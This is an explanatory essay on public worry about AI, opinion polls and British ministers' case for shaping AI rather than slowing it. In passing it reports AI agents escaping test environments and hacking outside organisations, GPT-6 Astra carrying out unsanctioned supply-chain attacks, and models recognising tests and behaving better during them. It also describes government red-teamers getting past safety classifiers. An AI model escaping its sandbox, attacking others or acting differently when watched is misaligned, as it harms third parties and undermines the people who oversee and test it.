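# Public Worry About AI and the Case for Shaping It Rather Than Stepping Back

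## What "shaping" AI and "stepping back" from it can mean

Many governments say that people are right to worry about artificial intelligence (AI), and that the answer is to take part in building and governing it, because others will build it anyway. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, expressed most of this view in one answer at the start of December 2026. Times Radio asked him whether he agreed with an AI expert who had said that the possibility of human extinction kept her up at night. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he replied. He added that in the long term Britain could only reduce the risks if "you build this stuff here, shaped by our values". Lynch (2026) reported the exchange for the Press Association in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*, and LBC ran the same report with his full answer.

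Times Radio raised the risk of extinction. In his answer, Narayan added what he called "the most chronic risk" of the last wave of technology, that Britain failed to build its own and so became "beholden to companies elsewhere". He gave this as a big reason for leaving the technology business for politics. His long-run remedy for both risks is to build technology in Britain.

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, had for some time combined concern about AI with enthusiasm. Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI*, a profile from when he was new to the job, describes a former technology investor who wanted people to discuss catastrophic and everyday risks in a "yes, and" way. Lewin's *UK AI minister Kanishka Narayan* (2025), a podcast interview with him about Britain's opportunities, is headed by the line "We would like to go even faster". By October 2026 he was asking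 the government to find a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

### Frontier AI and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be an ordinary one now. A general-purpose system can draft a letter, write a program and answer a question about tax, unlike a narrow system that only plays chess or ranks search results. This usage is close to that in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the research on AI risk by more than 100 experts.

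A handful of companies build frontier AI. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, all of them American, and Chinese companies come next. A frontier state, meaning a state whose companies build frontier AI, is therefore chiefly the United States and after it China. A middle power is a state with influence but no leading frontier developer of its own, such as the United Kingdom or Australia. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner is American.)

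Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Writers disagree about how bad things must get before the term applies. Bengio and colleagues define it in their glossary as having "no clear path to regaining control". Their main text, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), says regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible", which includes cases where people could still regain it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, using a scale from Apollo Research. The lowest level is "deviation", harm that falls short of national consequences. "Bounded" loss of control causes severe damage that people can contain, though with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is as severe as possible, and permanent.

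Extinction is the most severe outcome on that scale, and some of the people who build AI take it seriously. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. The incidents so far look like deviations. In July OpenAI said that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* recounts this and similar admissions from Anthropic and Meta. Bengio and colleagues also describe passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they are no longer in charge, even though no system has escaped.

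The worry has sharpened because companies now use AI to build the next AI. The end point is called recursive self-improvement, where AI builds new and better models without human involvement. If a model does much of the research and engineering for its successor, the successor arrives sooner, and since it does the same work better, the model after that arrives sooner still. People have less time to test each model and write less of it themselves. A fault that testers miss in one model may also pass into the models it helps to build. Nobody knows how far this will go. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that in late November Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, told MPs that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", and passed on a warning from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier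 models.

### Ways of stepping back

Stepping back means declining to take part in AI, or taking part more slowly. At least five policies fit that description, and they have little in common.

- A unilateral slowdown by a frontier state. The United States, say, caps the computing power that its companies may use to train models, whatever China does. The present American government wants the opposite: as Associated Press notes, President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top priority.
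- A middle power declining to host or fund development. It refuses sites for data centres, or ends its grants and tax breaks. What it withholds is its own land, electricity and money, and companies may still do the work somewhere else.
- Refusing to adopt AI. A person, a hospital or a ministry leaves the models alone. This needs no developer and no treaty, so a village can do it as easily as a superpower.
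- A coordinated slowdown. Several developers or states slow down on the condition that the others do. Its advocates often call it pacing.
- A prohibition. A law or treaty forbids some kind of system or activity to everyone it binds. It can be very broad (no more frontier models) or quite narrow (no model may train its successor unsupervised).

These policies overlap in some cases. If a frontier state prohibits frontier AI within its own borders and asks nothing of other states, that is the most extreme form of unilateral slowdown, while a prohibition by treaty is a coordinated slowdown. It still helps to specify which policy is being discussed, because an objection to one may not apply to another. For example, "China will not stop" is an objection to a unilateral American slowdown, but if the proposal is a coordinated slowdown that includes China, China's refusal means that the slowdown never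 starts.

Politicians pay attention to how these words sound. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called in September for a treaty on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). In the letter, which LBC quotes, he added that he meant "Not a ban on innovation or scientific endeavour".

### Ways of shaping

Shaping AI means taking part to try to influence how it is built and used. This can involve building, adopting, testing, regulating or negotiating. The British government, for example, is currently trying all five.

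Narayan's remedy is to build, but his phrase "this stuff" doesn't specify what Britain would build. A British company would make the country a frontier state if it trained frontier models, but not if it designed chips or sold software on top of an American model. A minister could fairly describe any of these as building AI in Britain.

After Narayan's Times Radio interview, LBC asked him about a newspaper report that officials were using AI to write policy papers. He defended the practice, saying the technology should do the core research and writing so that officials can concentrate on judgment. Simply adopting AI gives a government little say over how companies make it. A ministry that buys only from developers who open their models to outside auditors is also shaping AI, because it is trying to influence those developers.

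AISI is responsible for testing, and its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to Associated Press figures. It tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before the public release. But its work depends on access to the models. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. In October LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* reported that the White House had also temporarily barred Britain from the latest American models, then reversed the ban after Narayan lobbied against it. By then AISI's scientists were testing the newest systems, including Google's Gemini.

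The regulation Narayan announced that month was mostly about defence. The government would look at strengthening its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to better protect hospitals and utilities from attacks by people or AI agents. This kind of rule applies to organisations that AI might harm. A government could instead put duties on AI developers, which is what people more often mean by regulating AI.

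Governments can also try to shape AI through negotiation. Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, at the end of Britain's presidency. The leaders of Finland and Norway had already launched an appeal on 21 September 2026, published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). More than 20 leaders backed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they want developers to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to agree common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification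 and convene governments when AI systems cross defined thresholds of capability. None of this is binding yet. Neither frontier state signed the appeal, and Britain was not listed as a backer at the launch.

### Hard cases

Suppose a town refuses permission for a data centre for training and running AI models, while its residents go on using such models every day, which run on machines in another town. Whether the town has stepped back from AI depends on whether "the town" means the council, which declined to host it, or the residents, who have adopted it. It also depends on why the councillors objected. If they were thinking about noise and electricity prices, they may have had no view on AI at all.

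A state that regulates AI but builds none is harder to classify. It lacks what matters in the long term by Narayan's standard, but it is shaping AI by the definition used here, because regulating is a way of taking part. Several signatories of the September call are more or less in this position. It would also be odd to say that such a state has stepped back from building, because most countries never had a company that could train a frontier model and so never had the option.

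A company that halts training for two weeks to repair its safeguards, while its rivals carry on, meets the definition of a unilateral slowdown. But it has not withdrawn from AI development, just as a factory that stops the line to fix a machine has not withdrawn from manufacturing. The halt might delay the company's next model by two weeks, or not at all if the company catches up in time for the planned release date. Either way, the company is shaping AI during the halt, because repairing its safeguards is an attempt to influence how AI is built.

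Finally, a government might offer to stop building AI if its rival does. Until the rival answers, the government is negotiating and may well keep building at full speed. If the rival accepts and both stop, the same policy becomes a coordinated slowdown. Because the policy is conditional, the government could accurately be described as either for or against stopping.

### Acts that do both, and acts that do neither

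Mandatory testing before release is a form of regulation, but it also delays release. A company has to hold its model back until the testers finish, and may have to hold it back for good if the model fails. The Straits Times correctly observed that the text of the September call does not outright propose a slowdown, but a sufficiently demanding test would cause one.

Limits on recursive self-improvement combine shaping and stepping back more openly. Three days after the leaders' call, a group of AI governance organisations urged such limits in the *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026). The campaign group Future of Life Institute wanted them immediately. Its policy director responded directly to the heads of state in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026). Such a limit is a rule about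 how companies may build AI, but it would also close off what may be the fastest way to build it. Its supporters want to shape AI by slowing one part of its development, so it doesn't help to ask whether they want to shape AI or step back from it.

Adoption can be split up in the same way. Bengio and colleagues list three features of an AI system's surroundings that bear on loss of control: how critical the processes it touches are; what it can access, such as the internet and cloud computing; and what it is allowed to do, such as running code or making payments. A government might let AI draft its policy papers but keep it away from the electricity grid, and that refusal would itself be a rule about how people use AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that restrictions in critical settings may forfeit benefits, while broad deployment raises the risk if the safeguards turn out to be inadequate.

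Some policies neither shape AI nor step back from it. A country that buys whatever AI is on sale, on the seller's terms, and passes no rules about it has hardly stepped back, since its people may use AI all day, but it isn't trying to influence the technology either. Narayan described something close to this on Times Radio when he said Britain had become beholden to foreign companies, and he contrasted it with building at home. He did not mention slowing down, alone or with others, in that answer.

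## What people worry about, and what the polls measure

Governments that want to shape AI usually start by agreeing with the public that AI is worrying. They say less about what worries people or what people want done about it. Pollsters have asked Americans about both many times since 2025, and people elsewhere less often. The answers are easy to misread because being "worried about AI" can mean at least four things.

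A person may feel anxious about AI. They may judge a risk from AI to be high, which people can do without feeling anxious. They may want a policy, such as regulating AI, slowing it down or stopping it. Or AI may have high salience for them, meaning that it matters a lot to them when they vote or act, whatever their opinion of it.

### Having one without the others

RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes an Ipsos poll in which 63 per cent of American adults agreed that AI products and services made them nervous. In the same poll, 63 per cent expected to use AI tools more in the future, so at least a quarter of respondents must have said both. For them, anxiety doesn't lead even to avoiding AI tools, the mildest form of stepping back.

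Anxiety about AI can also end in resignation. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

People can also be concerned about a risk without thinking it is high. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 73 per cent. In October, Ipsos asked Americans how big the risk of human extinction was, in a poll for ABC News and the Washington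 Post. Only 33 per cent said the growth of AI brought a high risk, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The two pollsters use different methods, but the 40-point gap probably has more to do with their questions. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty has good reason to be concerned, but might not call the risk high.

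People who think AI is risky don't always want less of it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Britain, about six military uses of AI, from advising officers to killing without human control. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of these uses, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity, which is close to the reasoning of ministers who want to build AI because others will. The survey can't show that seeing AI as risky causes people to support its military use.

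People can also want a policy without being anxious, just as they can want cars to be crash-tested without being afraid to drive. In the Quinnipiac poll, 25 per cent of respondents were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, about human survival, yet 86 per cent of the whole sample wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards. Those figures add up to 111 per cent, so at least about one in ten respondents must have held both views.

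What people want also depends on whom they trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of Americans. People who saw AI as riskier or trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing or banning AI, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Two people who are equally afraid of AI may therefore disagree about a ban because only one thinks the government could run it properly.

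Salience is the hardest of the four to measure with an ordinary AI poll, because the pollster has already brought up AI. A voter may tell a pollster that AI is moving far too fast and then vote entirely on the price of petrol. Another may make opposing a local data centre her main political cause without having any opinion about AI. To measure salience, researchers have to compare AI with other issues, as exit polls and issue rankings do, or look at how people behave.

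### "Too fast"

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults online and by telephone on 24–28 September 2026. The margin of sampling error was plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four per cent said that AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 per cent said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities in both parties said too quickly, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans giving that answer.

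The respondents came from a probability panel, whose organisers choose at random whom to invite. Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and their results can be badly wrong. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites an opt-in poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center, a large non-partisan polling organisation, put the same question to its probability panel, the figure was 3 per cent.

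Polls using different methods have found roughly the same result on the pace of AI. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 6 in 10 registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, while 6 per cent thought it was moving too slowly. YouGov, which uses an opt-in panel, found in May 2026 that 71 per cent thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the Fox News poll, voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say "too quickly", whereas AP-NORC found more concern among the young.

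The answer "too fast" doesn't show a government which remedy people want. Someone who gives it might want a unilateral American slowdown or a coordinated one, or might only wish that things had gone differently. Quinnipiac came closer to a policy question by offering four views of what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, likewise concluded that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Even Quinnipiac's "stop" option might in practice be close to mandatory testing, since development could resume once someone had evaluated the systems.

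AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Around half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with countries like China. Republicans gave competition a higher priority than Democrats did. But respondents rated each goal separately and could call all of them very important, so the poll doesn't show how many would give up some human control over AI to stay ahead of China.

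People who want the government to act don't have much faith in the people who would do it, either. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats and 21 per cent trusted the Republicans. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Which harms people name, and how opinion has moved

In the October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, fewer people rated extinction a high risk than any other harm. Hacking of secure computer systems came first (73 per cent), followed by the elimination of many jobs (65 per cent), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62 per cent) and growing economic inequality (54 per cent). Losing the ability to make decisions resembles passive loss of control, and nearly twice as many Americans rated it a high risk as did so for extinction.

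When Quinnipiac asked respondents in September which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The distinction matters for policy because rules against misuse restrict who can use a model and for what, but a model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous no matter who its customers are.

Jobs come up in almost every poll. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents in March 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56 per cent in April 2025. Only 30 per cent feared for their own job, up from 21 per cent. Similarly, 57 per cent of respondents to the October poll said AI was bad for society, but only 49 per cent said it was bad for them personally. Many people are evidently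 worried on other people's behalf. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) adds that a growing majority feared AI would damage education.

Public opinion of AI has become more negative over the past five years. Roser notes that in 2021, Pew respondents who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one. In June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one (52 per cent against 9). The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because Pew's 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a definition. The share of Quinnipiac respondents who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points in the year to March 2026, to 55 per cent.

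It was still 53 per cent in September, despite news in the intervening months of AI agents escaping their tests and hacking other companies. Other measures did change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that month that 53 per cent of Democrats, but only 29 per cent of Republicans, considered the risks of AI very serious. Perhaps news about rogue agents changes how dangerous people think AI is without changing what they expect from it in their daily lives.

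Americans are using AI more even as they turn against it. In a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) published in March, 51 per cent said they had used AI tools to research a topic, up from 37 per cent a year before. The share who volunteered that they had never used such tools fell from 33 to 27 per cent.

How hostile the public appears depends partly on the answers a poll offers. Pew offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37 per cent of Americans chose, while 9 per cent gave a positive answer and 52 per cent a negative one. The October poll had no middle answer, and 42 per cent called AI good for society while 57 per cent took a negative view. Since the negative shares are similar, mildly favourable people probably choose a middle answer when there is one. Pew's ratio of five negative answers to one positive is accurate, but it makes the public sound more hostile than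 it is.

### A seven-country experiment

Respondents can approve of every goal when they rate them one at a time, but a conjoint experiment makes them choose. The researchers describe each policy as a bundle of features, pick the features at random, and ask each respondent which of two policies they prefer. Respondents don't have to say how much they value safety or innovation. Because the features are random, any feature that appears more often in the chosen policies than in the rejected ones must have made respondents more likely to choose a policy.

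Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment with 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. Each person read a short account of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and compared three pairs of proposed regulations for each area. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to make people safer from AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

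The purpose of a proposal mattered most. Proposals for safety won about 56 per cent of the time and proposals for innovation about 44 per cent, a difference of 12 percentage points. These figures slightly understate the preference, because in about 43 per cent of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose. When the purposes differed, the safety proposal must have won about 60 per cent of the time (50, plus 6 divided by 0.57). The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large, at roughly 3 percentage points each.

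This table of Lundgren and Tallberg's results shows how the countries differed. The last column gives average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Who should write the rules | Level | AI requires regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Strong | Government | International | 5.54 |
| Germany | Strong | Government | International | 5.30 |
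| United States | Strong | Government | No clear preference | 5.40 |
| Brazil | Somewhat weaker | Firms, slightly | International | 5.28 |
| South Africa | Somewhat weaker | No clear preference | International | 5.07 |
| India | Modest | No clear preference | International | 4.77 |
| China | Same direction, not statistically significant | Government | National | 5.59 |

The public prefers international rules to national ones in every country surveyed except the United States and China, the two frontier states, whose agreement a coordinated slowdown would most need. American respondents had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules, which might partly reflect what their government says. Chinese respondents also rated all the proposals higher than anyone else did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to how people there tend to answer surveys. Still, a leader in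 Washington or Beijing who wanted a treaty couldn't count on the public to demand one.

Respondents who saw AI as riskier or less predictable chose safety more often. Left-right ideology made no difference to their choices. Educated, well-paid people in managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. Ministers and their advisers mostly come from that group, so they may underestimate how much other people want safety to come first.

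About 39 per cent of participants failed an attention check, which told them to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". In India more than half failed. Participants also chose whichever proposal came first 56 per cent of the time. Careless answers pull every result towards 50–50, and preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed the check. A more basic limit is that both options were regulations, so the experiment shows what people want AI rules to achieve, but not how much progress they would give up to have them.

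### "Even if China gets ahead"

Some pollsters do mention a drawback of caution. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77 per cent of Americans wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The 86 per cent who backed independent safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll did so "even if it slows down AI development". Both questions present delay as the drawback, but ministers who argue that others will build AI anyway are concerned that a rival will get there first.

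In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach to AI development that would manage potential risks and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 favoured the careful approach and 2 in 10 the rapid one. The question gave the benefit of each option but not its drawback, so a respondent could easily have picked the careful approach believing that America would stay ahead anyway.

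In April 2026, the American polling company Change Research explicitly asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh stricter AI rules against America's lead over China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred the rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead. More Republicans chose the rules than opposed them. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, a majority also wanted to maintain America's lead and to slow China's development of AI. Voters want both the rules and the lead, but most put the rules first when they have to choose. However, the 2026 question presented losing the lead only as a possibility, and it is hard to know how people would answer if the loss were certain.

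The best evidence that mentioning China changes minds is older and weaker. In 2024 America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned polling project, asked voters about the pace of AI development, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then asked again. The share wanting policies to let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 per cent, while half of the voters still wanted limits. This kind of before-and-after test is crude, because some respondents will guess what the pollster wants and oblige, while others will stick to their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent. A better design would give the China prompt to a random half of the sample and compare the two halves. Still, it is plausible that the threat of a rival moves a sizeable minority but leaves more people in favour of limits than of speed.

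That project announced its result under a heading about how the Chinese threat changes opinion. In the same year, TIME reported on polling it had received exclusively, in which a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing China with AI "unconstrained by domestic regulations". The two findings are compatible. Poll sponsors rarely need to falsify anything, because they choose the wording ("unconstrained" makes racing sound reckless), the order of the questions and the headline. They can also withhold polls that disappoint them, so even honest sponsored polls may together give a slanted picture.

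Neutral pollsters can give different impressions too. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 79 per cent of Americans said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, though they still preferred to keep safety rules even if development slowed. A year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for America to lead. The apparent drop nearly disappears when the 34 per cent who told Pew that leading was somewhat important are included, which brings the total to 77 per cent, close to Gallup's 79. Older Americans were much more likely to think leadership extremely or very important, at 56 per cent of those over 65 against 26 per cent of those under 30.

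Many people answer these questions without knowing who is ahead. Thirty-six per cent of Pew's respondents thought China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, and only 12 per cent thought the reverse, although the best-known frontier companies are all American. A third weren't sure. To someone who believes China is already in front, a question about ceding the lead to China describes a loss that has already happened. If those people learned their country was ahead, some might become more eager to protect the lead, and others might conclude that America could slow down without falling behind.

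## The government case for shaping AI, premise by premise

In 2026, several ministers who told people they were right to worry about AI tried to explain why Britain should still hurry to build and use it.

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, was more interested in using AI than in building it. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (2026), she argued that Britain shouldn't try to beat the United States or China on data centres, but could adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. She said that since the industrial revolution, the countries that gained most from a new general-purpose technology included those that used it most widely, not just those that invented it. She also wanted more British AI companies, so that the country would rely less on others. The government would keep moving fast, she said, "because that is what other countries are doing".

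In *Mais Lecture 2026*, delivered in March, Rachel Reeves argued as chancellor that the state should help to shape AI in the common interest. She rejected both ignoring AI, which would let countries with different values shape and own it, and leaving it to the market, which would let a wealthy few decide who benefits. She accepted that Britain can't own the whole "stack", meaning the chips, data centres, models and applications that AI depends on. But she said it should have a "sovereign edge" in the parts it is good at, such as chip design and cyber security. Dan Tomlinson, a Treasury minister, made a similar argument before the lecture. He warned that running away from AI would leave its benefits "flowing to other countries", according to LBC's *Minister plays down job losses*.

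Kendall gave the fullest version of the case in April at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. "We must shape this technology, not just be shaped by it," she said in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026). She said that calls to pause AI amounted to a "double betrayal" of British talent and British interests, and that a pause would leave AI "to be exploited by other nations to their advantage and our disadvantage". She added that many of her counterparts abroad agreed. In June, she repeated the point in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026) and said that public worries about jobs could hold back adoption if ministers ignored them.

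Kanishka Narayan emphasises ownership more. He told founders that in order to steer, "we need to get to the front of the bus", by which he meant that Britain needs to own more technology before it can demand more influence over it (*Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*, 2026). He told The Sunday Times that "over the last 15 years, we basically sat out the tech revolution", and that this had left Britain less productive and more dependent on the United States. According to Eastern Eye's *Britain must shape AI future, not rely on others, says Kanishka Narayan*, he wants Britain to use global technology "on your terms" rather than do without it.

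None of the ministers set the argument out formally. Put together, it seems to go like this:

1. Other countries will build frontier AI whatever Britain does.
2. Countries that take part will influence AI, and those that don't will have to accept what others give them.
3. British influence would make AI better.
4. Taking part costs Britain less than it gains.
5. Britain has no better option, such as joining a workable agreement to slow down.

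Therefore Britain should take part.

Part of the ministers' case doesn't depend on all of these premises. If AI helps hospitals treat stroke patients sooner, as Kendall says it does, then Britain has a reason to buy it even if buying it gives Britain no influence. But that argument is about growth and public services, so it doesn't reassure people who fear that humans will lose control of AI. The ministers say they take those people seriously. To reassure them, Britain's involvement would have to make AI safer, which depends on the second and third premises.

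### Inevitable, but open to influence

The first premise, that Britain can't change what happens, contradicts the second, that Britain can. Narayan asserted both in July, when his job as AI minister became a cabinet post. Capacity's *The changing role of AI leaders as global priorities evolve* (2026) reported that he described AI as inevitable and said nations had a narrow window to shape it or be shaped by it.

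The two claims are consistent only if AI's pace is fixed but its character can be changed. A Victorian town might have had no hope of stopping a railway but a good chance of moving the station. Kendall drew this kind of distinction at Bloomberg when she said of jobs that "whilst change is inevitable, the consequences are not".

The premise that others will go ahead is fairly easy to accept for a country with no leading frontier developer (the hard evidence on this concerns Washington and Beijing). The premise that the character of the change can be separated from its pace is harder to accept. Suppose that AI will eventually replace a third of office jobs. Most of the people affected could retire or retrain if that took 30 years, but not if it took five. Narayan himself told The Sunday Times that he couldn't promise an easy transition because the change was happening at an unprecedented speed.

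The same goes for safety. Powell and Jung (2026) wrote *Acceleration is not a strategy* for the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive British think tank. They warn that AI capabilities are outpacing safety work, partly because models can now recognise tests and behave better during them. If researchers need three years to learn how to control a kind of system that arrives in two, its builders' good values won't help much. So a government that gives up on influencing the pace of AI also gives up some of its influence over AI's character.

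Ministers don't consistently treat the pace of AI as fixed, either. Kendall wants wide adoption partly because it creates demand for more innovation. If British demand can speed AI up a little, its absence could slow AI down a little. Both effects are probably small, since Britain is a small part of the world market, but a minister can't reasonably count the first and ignore the second.

### When taking part means winning

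In the American version of the argument, taking part means winning. President Trump's administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. The reasoning is that whoever wins will decide what everyone else has to live with.

Kendall used some of the same language at Bloomberg ("You run your fastest race to win"), but she meant the race to adopt AI. Britain can win that race without harming other countries much. If French hospitals also adopt AI quickly, British patients are no worse off. The race to build the most powerful system is different, because only one country can come first.

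The two versions also have opposite strengths and weaknesses. The claim that AI will advance whatever we do is most plausible for a country like Britain and least plausible for the United States. American companies are at the frontier, so if they all slowed down, the frontier would too, at least until Chinese companies caught up. The claim that taking part brings influence is most plausible for the United States and much less plausible for Britain. This is a problem because the argument needs both claims to be true of the same country, and the countries with the most power to change what AI is like also have the most power to change how fast it arrives.

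Britain also faces a practical conflict, because it hopes to influence models that American companies build, while the American government increasingly wants to decide who sees them.

### What testing has changed

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing institute, is the best evidence that Britain can influence frontier AI without building it. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says AISI works with developers to help governments understand the risks and to help the companies make their systems more secure.

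OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such project. From May 2025, AISI's researchers tried to get past the safeguards against using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological harm. When they found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the researchers tried again. The two teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and in response OpenAI fixed the products, changed how it enforced its rules and retrained some of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. By the end, AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger.

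Anthropic had a similar experience with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Government testers found several ways around the classifiers that protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of fixing that one flaw, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

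These changes affect products that millions of people use, and Britain got them without owning a frontier company. However, both accounts come from the companies, which had strong reasons to look cooperative. It is also hard to know what would have happened without AISI, because OpenAI says that its wider testing took more than 5,000 hours and involved other outside partners, who might have found some of the same weaknesses. The gains were also partial. AISI's December 2025 review of the field found that safeguards had improved but remained vulnerable, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025).

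The changes also mostly address misuse. A better classifier makes it harder for a person to get dangerous help from a model, but it does much less to stop a model from doing something dangerous that nobody asked for.

On 28 September 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published an evaluation of the model's behaviour in simulations. Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI had also tested Astra before the release, but it could not have blocked the release whatever it found, because companies take part voluntarily.

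Testing has risks of its own. In the summer, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute was building both new controls on internet access and real-time monitoring to block agents that misbehave. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected that AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, use different assessments. This difference makes it harder to treat any one result as proof that a model is safe.

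### Access on American terms

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had done so. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, so Anthropic had not singled Britain out.

Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, citing Politico, quoted a senior official's explanation, "Because they're American companies". Earlier in the year the American government had already stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's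 *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

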